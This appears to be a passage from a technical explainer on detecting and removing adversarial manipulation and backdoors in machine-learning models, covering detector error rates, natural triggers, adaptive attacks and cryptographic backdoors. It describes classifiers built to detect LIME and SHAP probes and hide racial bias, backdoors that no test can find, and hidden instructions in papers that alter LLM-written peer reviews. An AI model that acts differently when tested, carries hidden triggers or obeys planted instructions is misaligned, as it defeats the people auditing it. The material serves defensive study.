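A tester could check the flagged inputs with a second test that has the same error rates. If the two tests are independent, the second flags 98 of the 99 manipulated inputs and 100 of the 9,999 clean ones, so about half of the inputs flagged twice are manipulated. A third independent test would raise that share to 99%.

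Two tests are independent here if a clean input that sets off the first is no more likely than any other clean input to set off the second. Two noise probes are seldom independent, because whatever makes an input unstable under one kind of noise often makes it unstable under another. If half of the clean inputs that set off the first probe also set off the second, about 5,000 false alarms remain, and only 1.9% of the double alarms are correct. Running the first probe again with more noisy copies doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same response more precisely.

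Different backdoor detectors also seem to raise false alarms on the same clean models. In TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were each misjudged by at least half of the teams. Some of that agreement could be chance, but the misjudged models also had things in common. In round five, half of them had been trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

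Many of the teams analysed weights or searched for triggers instead of adding noise, so these figures don't measure the overlap between noise probes. They do suggest that different methods can make the same mistakes. Even so, in round three, a classifier that used 17 detectors from three teams did better than one restricted to any single team's detectors. A selection of five did almost as well as all 17.

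### Innocent causes of an alarm

An input may raise an alarm simply because it is close to a decision boundary. If a gazelle in a photograph is half covered by leaves, weak noise can change the label from "gazelle" to "leaf" even though nobody has tampered with the photograph.

Unstable answers can still be accurate. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) had GPT-5 mini classify rows of data in 138 tasks, and adding noise significantly lowered its accuracy on 49 of them. They then ran 124 of the tasks without noise. The model tended to be more accurate on the noise-sensitive tasks than on the others, but its results also varied at least twice as much. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that its predictions on the noise-sensitive tasks may have been closer to the decision boundary.

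Rare or poor-quality data can also set off an alarm. A tester who sets the threshold with clear daytime photographs doesn't know how the classifier responds to blurred ones taken at night. The threshold is even less reliable when it is based on few clean examples. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses 256 clean examples to set thresholds for auditing text classifiers. Only about 13 of those lie above a threshold for 5% false alarms, and a threshold for 1% would depend on two or three.

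The researchers' method has the model explain its label and flags explanations that have unusually little in common with the text. In setting the thresholds, they included clean examples that the model had mislabelled, to allow for ordinary mistakes. The false alarm rate on new clean texts was at most 3.7%, below their 5% target, but those texts came from the same datasets as the examples used to set the thresholds.

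An alarm may occur because the data has changed since the tester set the threshold. In the blending test, the threshold for 1% false alarms was 2.33 standard deviations below the average entropy of clean images. If a new camera lowers that average by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations below it, and the false alarm rate rises to about 9%, or about 92,000 per million clean images. If alarms suddenly increase, the tester should check known clean images from the new source before concluding that an attack has begun. Liu and Zou recommend recalibrating periodically and having people review flagged inputs, because blocking them automatically could suppress harmless speech.

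Even if an alarm correctly reveals a backdoor, the person whose input set it off may be innocent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) planted backdoors in face recognition models, with sunglasses as the trigger. Other accessories also activated these backdoors, with an average success rate of 20% across 26 items. Someone could therefore accidentally set off a backdoor that somebody else had planted.

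### Natural features that act like triggers

A clean model can behave as if it had a backdoor. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) added a 25×25-pixel patch to pictures of hummingbirds, and a clean ImageNet classifier labelled 78% of them "junco", another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. Nobody had planted this response in the model, so Liu and colleagues call the patch a natural trigger.

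Natural triggers are common when classes look alike. One clean TrojAI model had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. A patch resembling one symbol could change the label, and two established scanners reported a backdoor. Liu and colleagues say noise-based scanners have the same problem, because similar classes can be as sensitive to perturbations as classes with a backdoor.

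EX-RAY checks triggers that another scanner has found. Suppose a trigger makes a model label sign A as sign B. EX-RAY compares the network's activations for pictures of the two signs and looks for the smallest set of features that it can swap to reverse both labels. It records these features in a mask, M₁, which gives each one a weight from 0 to 1. It then makes a second mask, M₂, from pictures of sign A with and without the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

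sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × the smaller of sum(M₁) and sum(M₂)

Here β is a cut-off between 0 and 1. In an invented network with four features, let M₁ be (1, 0.6, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0) has an overlap of 1.4 out of 1.6, or 88%, so it probably works by imitating sign B. A trigger with the mask (0, 0.2, 1, 0.4) has an overlap of only 13%. It relies mostly on features that don't normally distinguish the signs, which suggests someone planted it.

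The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the label by suppressing features of sign A without adding any of sign B. If the overlap is low, EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other. If both do, it still treats the trigger as natural.

These are the results when EX-RAY checked the findings of a scanner called ABS:

| Models and type of trigger | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
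|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, coloured shape | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| TrojAI round 2, photo filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| TrojAI round 3, coloured shape | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| TrojAI round 3, photo filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| TrojAI round 4, coloured shape | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| TrojAI round 4, photo filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |
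| ImageNet, patch | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

The researchers testing EX-RAY deliberately let ABS search for large triggers, which makes it flag many clean models. EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms but also dismissed up to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught.

In the first row, EX-RAY raises the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate from 2.3 to 21, so an alarm becomes much stronger evidence of a backdoor. But a third of the models in that row had backdoors. If one in 1,000 did, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct, even with EX-RAY.

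EX-RAY made both kinds of mistake when the trigger happened to resemble the classes or the classes were nearly identical. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red shape and the two signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. In one clean model, the signs were so similar that a small, arbitrary change could flip the label. The change didn't resemble either sign's distinguishing features, so EX-RAY left the false alarm in place.

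#### Later findings

Natural triggers are more widespread than the TrojAI road signs suggested. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 ordinary models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in each model. Existing scanners found at most 65. A patch of about 22×22 pixels made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed another model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

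The ImageNet patch worked on pictures of almost anything, so a resemblance between two particular classes can't fully explain its effect. Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the model's design and training method.

Reese and colleagues found that natural triggers were weaker than planted ones in a test on traffic signs. They searched for small patches on the signs that would make a model give the wrong label. After excluding patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, they found none that worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. However, large patches in the background were highly effective on clean models too. A high success rate is therefore better evidence that a trigger was planted if the trigger is small, but the patch that Tao and colleagues found was also small.

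Adversarial training may not prevent false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that TrojAI's organisers introduced it in round three to suppress natural triggers. But in rounds four and five, Reese and colleagues found that the clean models most teams misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the others. They didn't establish whether the training caused the errors.

### What a perturbation can prove

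Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a perturbation as an intervention in Judea Pearl's causal sense. If a tester removes only one line from a document and the model's answer changes more often than it does between repeat runs, removing the line caused the change. This conclusion applies only to the kind of perturbation tested, and it needs a control of the same size, such as removing a harmless line.

Causal claims are weaker when nobody changes the input. Reese and colleagues compared a classifier's errors on satellite photographs taken under different conditions. For a true class y and a feature Z, such as the time of day, they define the effect of changing Z from z′ to z as:

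P(error | do(Z = z), y) − P(error | do(Z = z′), y)

The word "do" means that someone sets the feature instead of observing it. The error rate for military facilities was significantly different in photographs taken between 8 and 9 a.m. But the researchers only sorted existing photographs, so they had to assume that the hour was unrelated to other features, such as the location. A tester can avoid that assumption by editing the photograph directly.

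Editing an input can't reveal anyone's purpose. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned to associate playing fields with schools, so it labels a military base with a football pitch "school". Hiding the pitch would show that it caused the error, but not whether the military built it to fool the classifier or to give soldiers somewhere to play.

This problem has already arisen in peer review. An author interviewed in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) had hidden a self-serving instruction in a paper for any language model that reviewed it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how the machine learning conference's organisers later hid instructions in submitted papers to expose reviewers who had broken the rules. These instructions subtly altered any review that a language model wrote. In both cases, removing the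 hidden text would change the model's review, so a masking test could raise the same alarm.

An instruction that demands praise is more likely to come from an author, but authors may also use instructions that don't benefit them. The author in the interview said that, in hindsight, they would have done so. Authors also may not know what their own papers contain. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, one researcher found a hidden prompt in the version of her paper that the organisers of another conference, NeurIPS, had prepared for reviewers.

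### Evidence of intent

A finding of intent needs evidence that innocent causes would rarely produce:

| Evidence | What it adds | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A recovered trigger works on many new inputs | The alarm wasn't a quirk of one input | A natural trigger |
| The trigger always leads to the same label or action | The errors aren't scattered, as they often are with ordinary fragility | A natural trigger, or a class that the model favours |
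| The trigger doesn't resemble the target class | Similar classes don't explain the effect | A chance association in the training data |
| The training data contain wrongly labelled examples with the trigger | This is probably how the model learned the behaviour | A systematic labelling mistake |
| The weights differ from the developer's original file | The model changed after its release | An undocumented update |
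| Access logs or messages show who made the change | They identify a person or account, and perhaps a motive | A stolen account, or an authorised test |

The conditions in the first two rows often occur together, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in a clean classifier meets both. A recovered trigger still gives the tester something specific to look for in the training data. In the traffic-sign tests, Reese and colleagues examined patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. When the original sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong label as that trigger.

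Records of where data and weights came from are more likely to be independent of a noise probe, because an unstable prediction doesn't alter them. They can also clear the developer of a backdoored model, who may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned web data. For the conference papers, comparing the author's original upload with the file sent to reviewers would show which side added the instruction.

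## What can a probe establish against someone who knows about it?

Testers measure a detector's miss rate on attacks they already have. An adaptive attacker, who knows which probe the tester uses and designs the manipulation to pass it, may get through far more often.

To fool an undefended classifier, an attacker needs an image that looks like a gazelle to a person but that the classifier labels "leaf". If the tester also checks how the classifier's scores respond to noise, the image's scores must respond as a real leaf photograph's would. This makes the search harder, and sometimes no alteration within the size limit meets every condition. But an attacker who knows the expected response can design for it too. Random noise doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to account for the typical response, not each individual draw.

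The odds formula for alarms has a counterpart for inputs that pass:

odds after a pass = odds before × (miss rate / share of clean inputs that pass)

If a probe detects 99% of manipulated inputs and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones, a pass divides the odds of manipulation by 99. If adaptive attackers reduce detection to 30%, a pass divides the odds by only about 1.4. If detection falls to 1%, the probe flags manipulated inputs as often as clean ones, so neither a pass nor an alarm changes the odds.

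Published detectors have often failed against determined attackers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial examples don't inherently have the properties researchers had attributed to them. Many of the methods missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The log-odds test was published in 2019 and defeated a year later by an attack designed for it. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published language-model defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

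### Models that recognise the test

Someone who supplies the whole model can also build it to distinguish perturbed inputs from natural ones, so that it behaves well on the perturbed ones and badly on the rest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this against LIME, which testers can use to find the features behind a biased decision, and SHAP, a related method that replaces some of an input's features with typical values.

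The researchers started with classifiers that used only one sensitive feature. One of them labelled every African American defendant in a set of Florida court records as likely to reoffend, and everyone else as unlikely to. They then made each classifier recognise perturbed records and use a harmless feature for those. In the table, "hidden" means that the sensitive feature no longer ranked as the most important. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased classifier on real records.

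| Records | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Biased decisions kept, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities (racial make-up) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants (sex) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

LIME adds a random number to every value in a record, which can produce a defendant who has spent a negative number of days in jail. Its perturbed copies are therefore easy to recognise, and the versions built to fool LIME kept all of their biased decisions on real records. The versions built to fool SHAP did not follow the bias in up to a quarter of their decisions on real records, probably because they mistook some of those records for perturbed copies.

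The deception works only if the classifier can tell real records from the probe's altered copies reasonably accurately. When Slack and colleagues used classifiers that couldn't do this well, LIME and SHAP both identified race again. Changing either method's settings made little difference, but a classifier built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. A tester may therefore gain something by keeping the choice of method secret, but probably not by hiding only its settings. *SHLIME* (2025), which looks for a remedy, repeated the comparison and again found LIME's copies clearly distinguishable from real data.

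These classifiers worked on small tables of data, but the reasoning applies to other probes. A model could learn to recognise pure static, blended photographs and scrambled spelling because they look unlike ordinary inputs, whereas a CV with a different common name still looks like an ordinary CV. The tester can also compare decisions on unaltered real records. In the Florida example this would expose the bias, because at least 91% of the decisions still match those of the classifier that used only race.

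### Turning a detector into a classifier

Researchers can judge a claim about detection without attacking the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that one can build a robust classifier from any robust detector.

The detector here either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε for a photograph if it labels the photograph correctly and, for every altered version up to ε away, either gives the right label or rejects the image. The new classifier has no option to reject, and works like this:

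1. Run the detector on the suspect image. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has altered the photograph by at most ε/2. The search will always find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is one and is within ε/2 of the suspect image. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of the suspect one, so it is at most ε from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label to an image it accepts within that distance of the original. The new classifier is therefore right for every alteration up to ε/2.

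For example, suppose ε is 8/255. If the attacker raises a colour value from 100 to 104, the search can go as high as 108, eight steps above the original. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two wrong digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

Conversely, by a similar argument, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, though the detector may reject some unaltered photographs.

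#### Checking published claims

A detector with 90% accuracy at 8/255 therefore implies that a classifier exists with at least 90% accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr made this comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra images scored about 79% at 4/255. The detector's result deserves as much doubt as a claim that classification accuracy had suddenly jumped from 79% to 90%.

Papers on detection often report only false alarms and misses, so Tramèr calculates a lower limit for the accuracy they claim:

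accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (ordinary errors + false alarms + misses)

For a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, this gives 100% − (5% + 20% + 19%) = 56%. Here are the results for that detector, one published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, and two methods from earlier sections:

| Detector | Images | Size limit | Claimed accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
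| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Length of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per colour value | 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |

Of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, although none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak.

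The log-odds test is one of the two that passed this check, but an adaptive attack still defeated it. A modest claim can still be false, so passing the check is not evidence that a detector works.

Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 classifier is about 74% accurate under changes of up to 8/255, so a claim that a detector does much better than that at 16/255 would now deserve the same suspicion.

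#### What the cost leaves open

The second step of the new classifier is far too slow to be practical. With ε at 8/255, each colour value of the suspect image can move up to four steps either way, which gives nine options. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so there are about 9^3,072 images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A cleverer search might find an accepted image sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to.

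A strong detection claim could therefore be true while the classifier it implies is too slow to run. Tramèr can't rule this out, but thinks it unlikely because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by using more computing time on each image. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images, but new images remain difficult. The evidence suggests that solving this takes more data, whereas the slow classifier needs no more data than the detector did.

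Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier provably takes an impractical amount of computing. The proof doesn't show that detection is equally hard on those tasks, so detection could be easier in practice for some problems.

Results from methods with mathematical guarantees fit Tramèr's view. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

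The proof works for any measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of altered characters in a text is such a measure, so the argument also covers attacks that use typing errors. It does not cover adversarial patches measured in the usual way, by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. A jailbreak written from scratch has no original to measure from, so the theorem has little bearing on detecting one.

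### Backdoors that no queries can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

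The first result concerns a bank that can only send applications to the classifier and read its decisions. For any classifier, the company can make a backdoored version such that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the two differ. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

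The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but the digital signatures that help secure bank websites depend on them.

Adding noise to the queries doesn't help. The proof rules out any efficient algorithm with a realistic chance of finding an input on which the two classifiers differ, and a noise probe is an efficient algorithm that draws random numbers, changes the input and sends the result. The original and backdoored versions will therefore show the same flip rate, entropy and response curve, except with negligible probability. If, for illustration, each probe had a 1 in 2^128 chance of finding an input on which they differ, a common standard in cryptography, a billion probes a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of success.

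Titration exposed backdoored image classifiers because poisoned training had also changed their response to noise. A cryptographic backdoor of this kind has no such side effect that a tester could measure.

Someone who can read the classifier's code might still notice the added mechanism. The second result rules this out for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Tests that add noise to the weights or activations are efficient algorithms, so they can't detect the backdoor either.

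This result needs stronger assumptions. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. For the other kind of network, the proof assumes that certain faint patterns, confined to a few of many dimensions, are hard to detect.

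The second result doesn't cover modern networks, because they learn the weights of every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Neither result applies to every backdoor. They suggest that attackers who only poison training data probably can't hide a backdoor this well, because statistical analysis can reveal the poisoning.

The bank could also check the company's work by asking for a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, but the bank would still have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself. They also help only if the bank knows which procedure it wants, and a bank may hire the company because it lacks that knowledge.

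### Certificates and a dishonest supplier

A smoothing certificate holds even against an attacker who has the weights and knows the noise strength. That knowledge only helps the attacker choose a larger perturbation or a different kind of change, neither of which the certificate covers.

Smoothing still gives some protection if the attacker also built the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging a model's scores over enough noise makes it insensitive to input changes much smaller than the noise, whoever trained it. The bank can then check on its own data that the averaged model is still accurate. But the bank has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. A company that knows the noise strength can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, and noise strong enough to protect against that might make the classifier useless.

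Other backdoors work without any change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The seller could add a secret blacklist of people the model always flags. If the model gives the same false answer for every input close to a blacklisted person's return, almost every noisy copy of that return gets the false answer, so smoothing gives it as well. The affected region is so small that the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

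### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proposes removing the effect of undetectable backdoors without looking for them. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of questions. To find 38 + 27, the user picks a random number, say 54, and has the program calculate:

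- 38 + 54 = 92
- 27 − 54 = 73 (−27, plus 100)
- 92 + 73 = 65 (165, minus 100)

The answer is right, and the user never asked for 38 + 27 directly. If each of the three calculations has an independent 85% chance of being right, all three are right 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer. With 101 repeats, the right answer gets a majority about 99% of the time.

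A noise probe tests inputs close to the suspect one, where the attacker may control every output. This method instead tests inputs spread over the whole range, where the model is mostly right, and uses known structure to work out the correct output for the suspect input. That structure is the rules of arithmetic for the faulty program, but for a machine learning model it has to come from the real pattern in the data.

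The simplest case is a pattern that is nearly a straight line. Suppose the true value is 2x + 1, but a backdoored model answers 50 when x is 3. The defender asks about x = 10 and x = 20 and gets 21 and 41. The line through those two points gives the correct value, 7, when x is 3.

When inputs have many features, the defender draws a random line through the suspect input, queries the model at two other points on the line, and extrapolates from the answers to the suspect input. Each point, taken alone, is a random draw from the whole population, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs will rarely affect it. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas training a new model would require more data for every added feature.

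Small errors grow when the defender extends the line. In the example, an answer of 21.5 instead of 21 at x = 10 would change the result from 7 to 7.85. With n features, the basic method guarantees a final error of at most δ only if most of the model's original errors are below δ/(20n). For 100 features and a final error of at most 10, most of the original errors must be below 0.005. The attacker can still control the answer within that final margin. If the noise in the true data is harmless, an improved version that uses some labelled data removes any systematic bias, but errors still grow almost as fast. For polynomial curves, they grow much faster.

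Another method works for yes-or-no features when the true rule depends strongly on a limited number of feature combinations, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model only to learn which combinations matter, then measures their effects on trusted data. This gives the defender a complete new model that contains nothing the attacker chose, except with negligible probability.

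Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. Their methods guarantee an answer that hardly depends on whether the model had a backdoor, but they don't guarantee that the answer is correct for every input. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few random samples, but usually has to assume the pattern in the data. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over their possible range, which isn't true of photographs or tax returns.

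There is also a proof that no method of this kind can work efficiently on all data. If the defender can only query the model and knows nothing about the data's structure, cleaning the model requires about as much data as training a new one. Access to the weights might make cleaning more efficient, but this is still an open question. For now, a tax authority with enough trusted data to clean an arbitrary model could use the same data to train its own.
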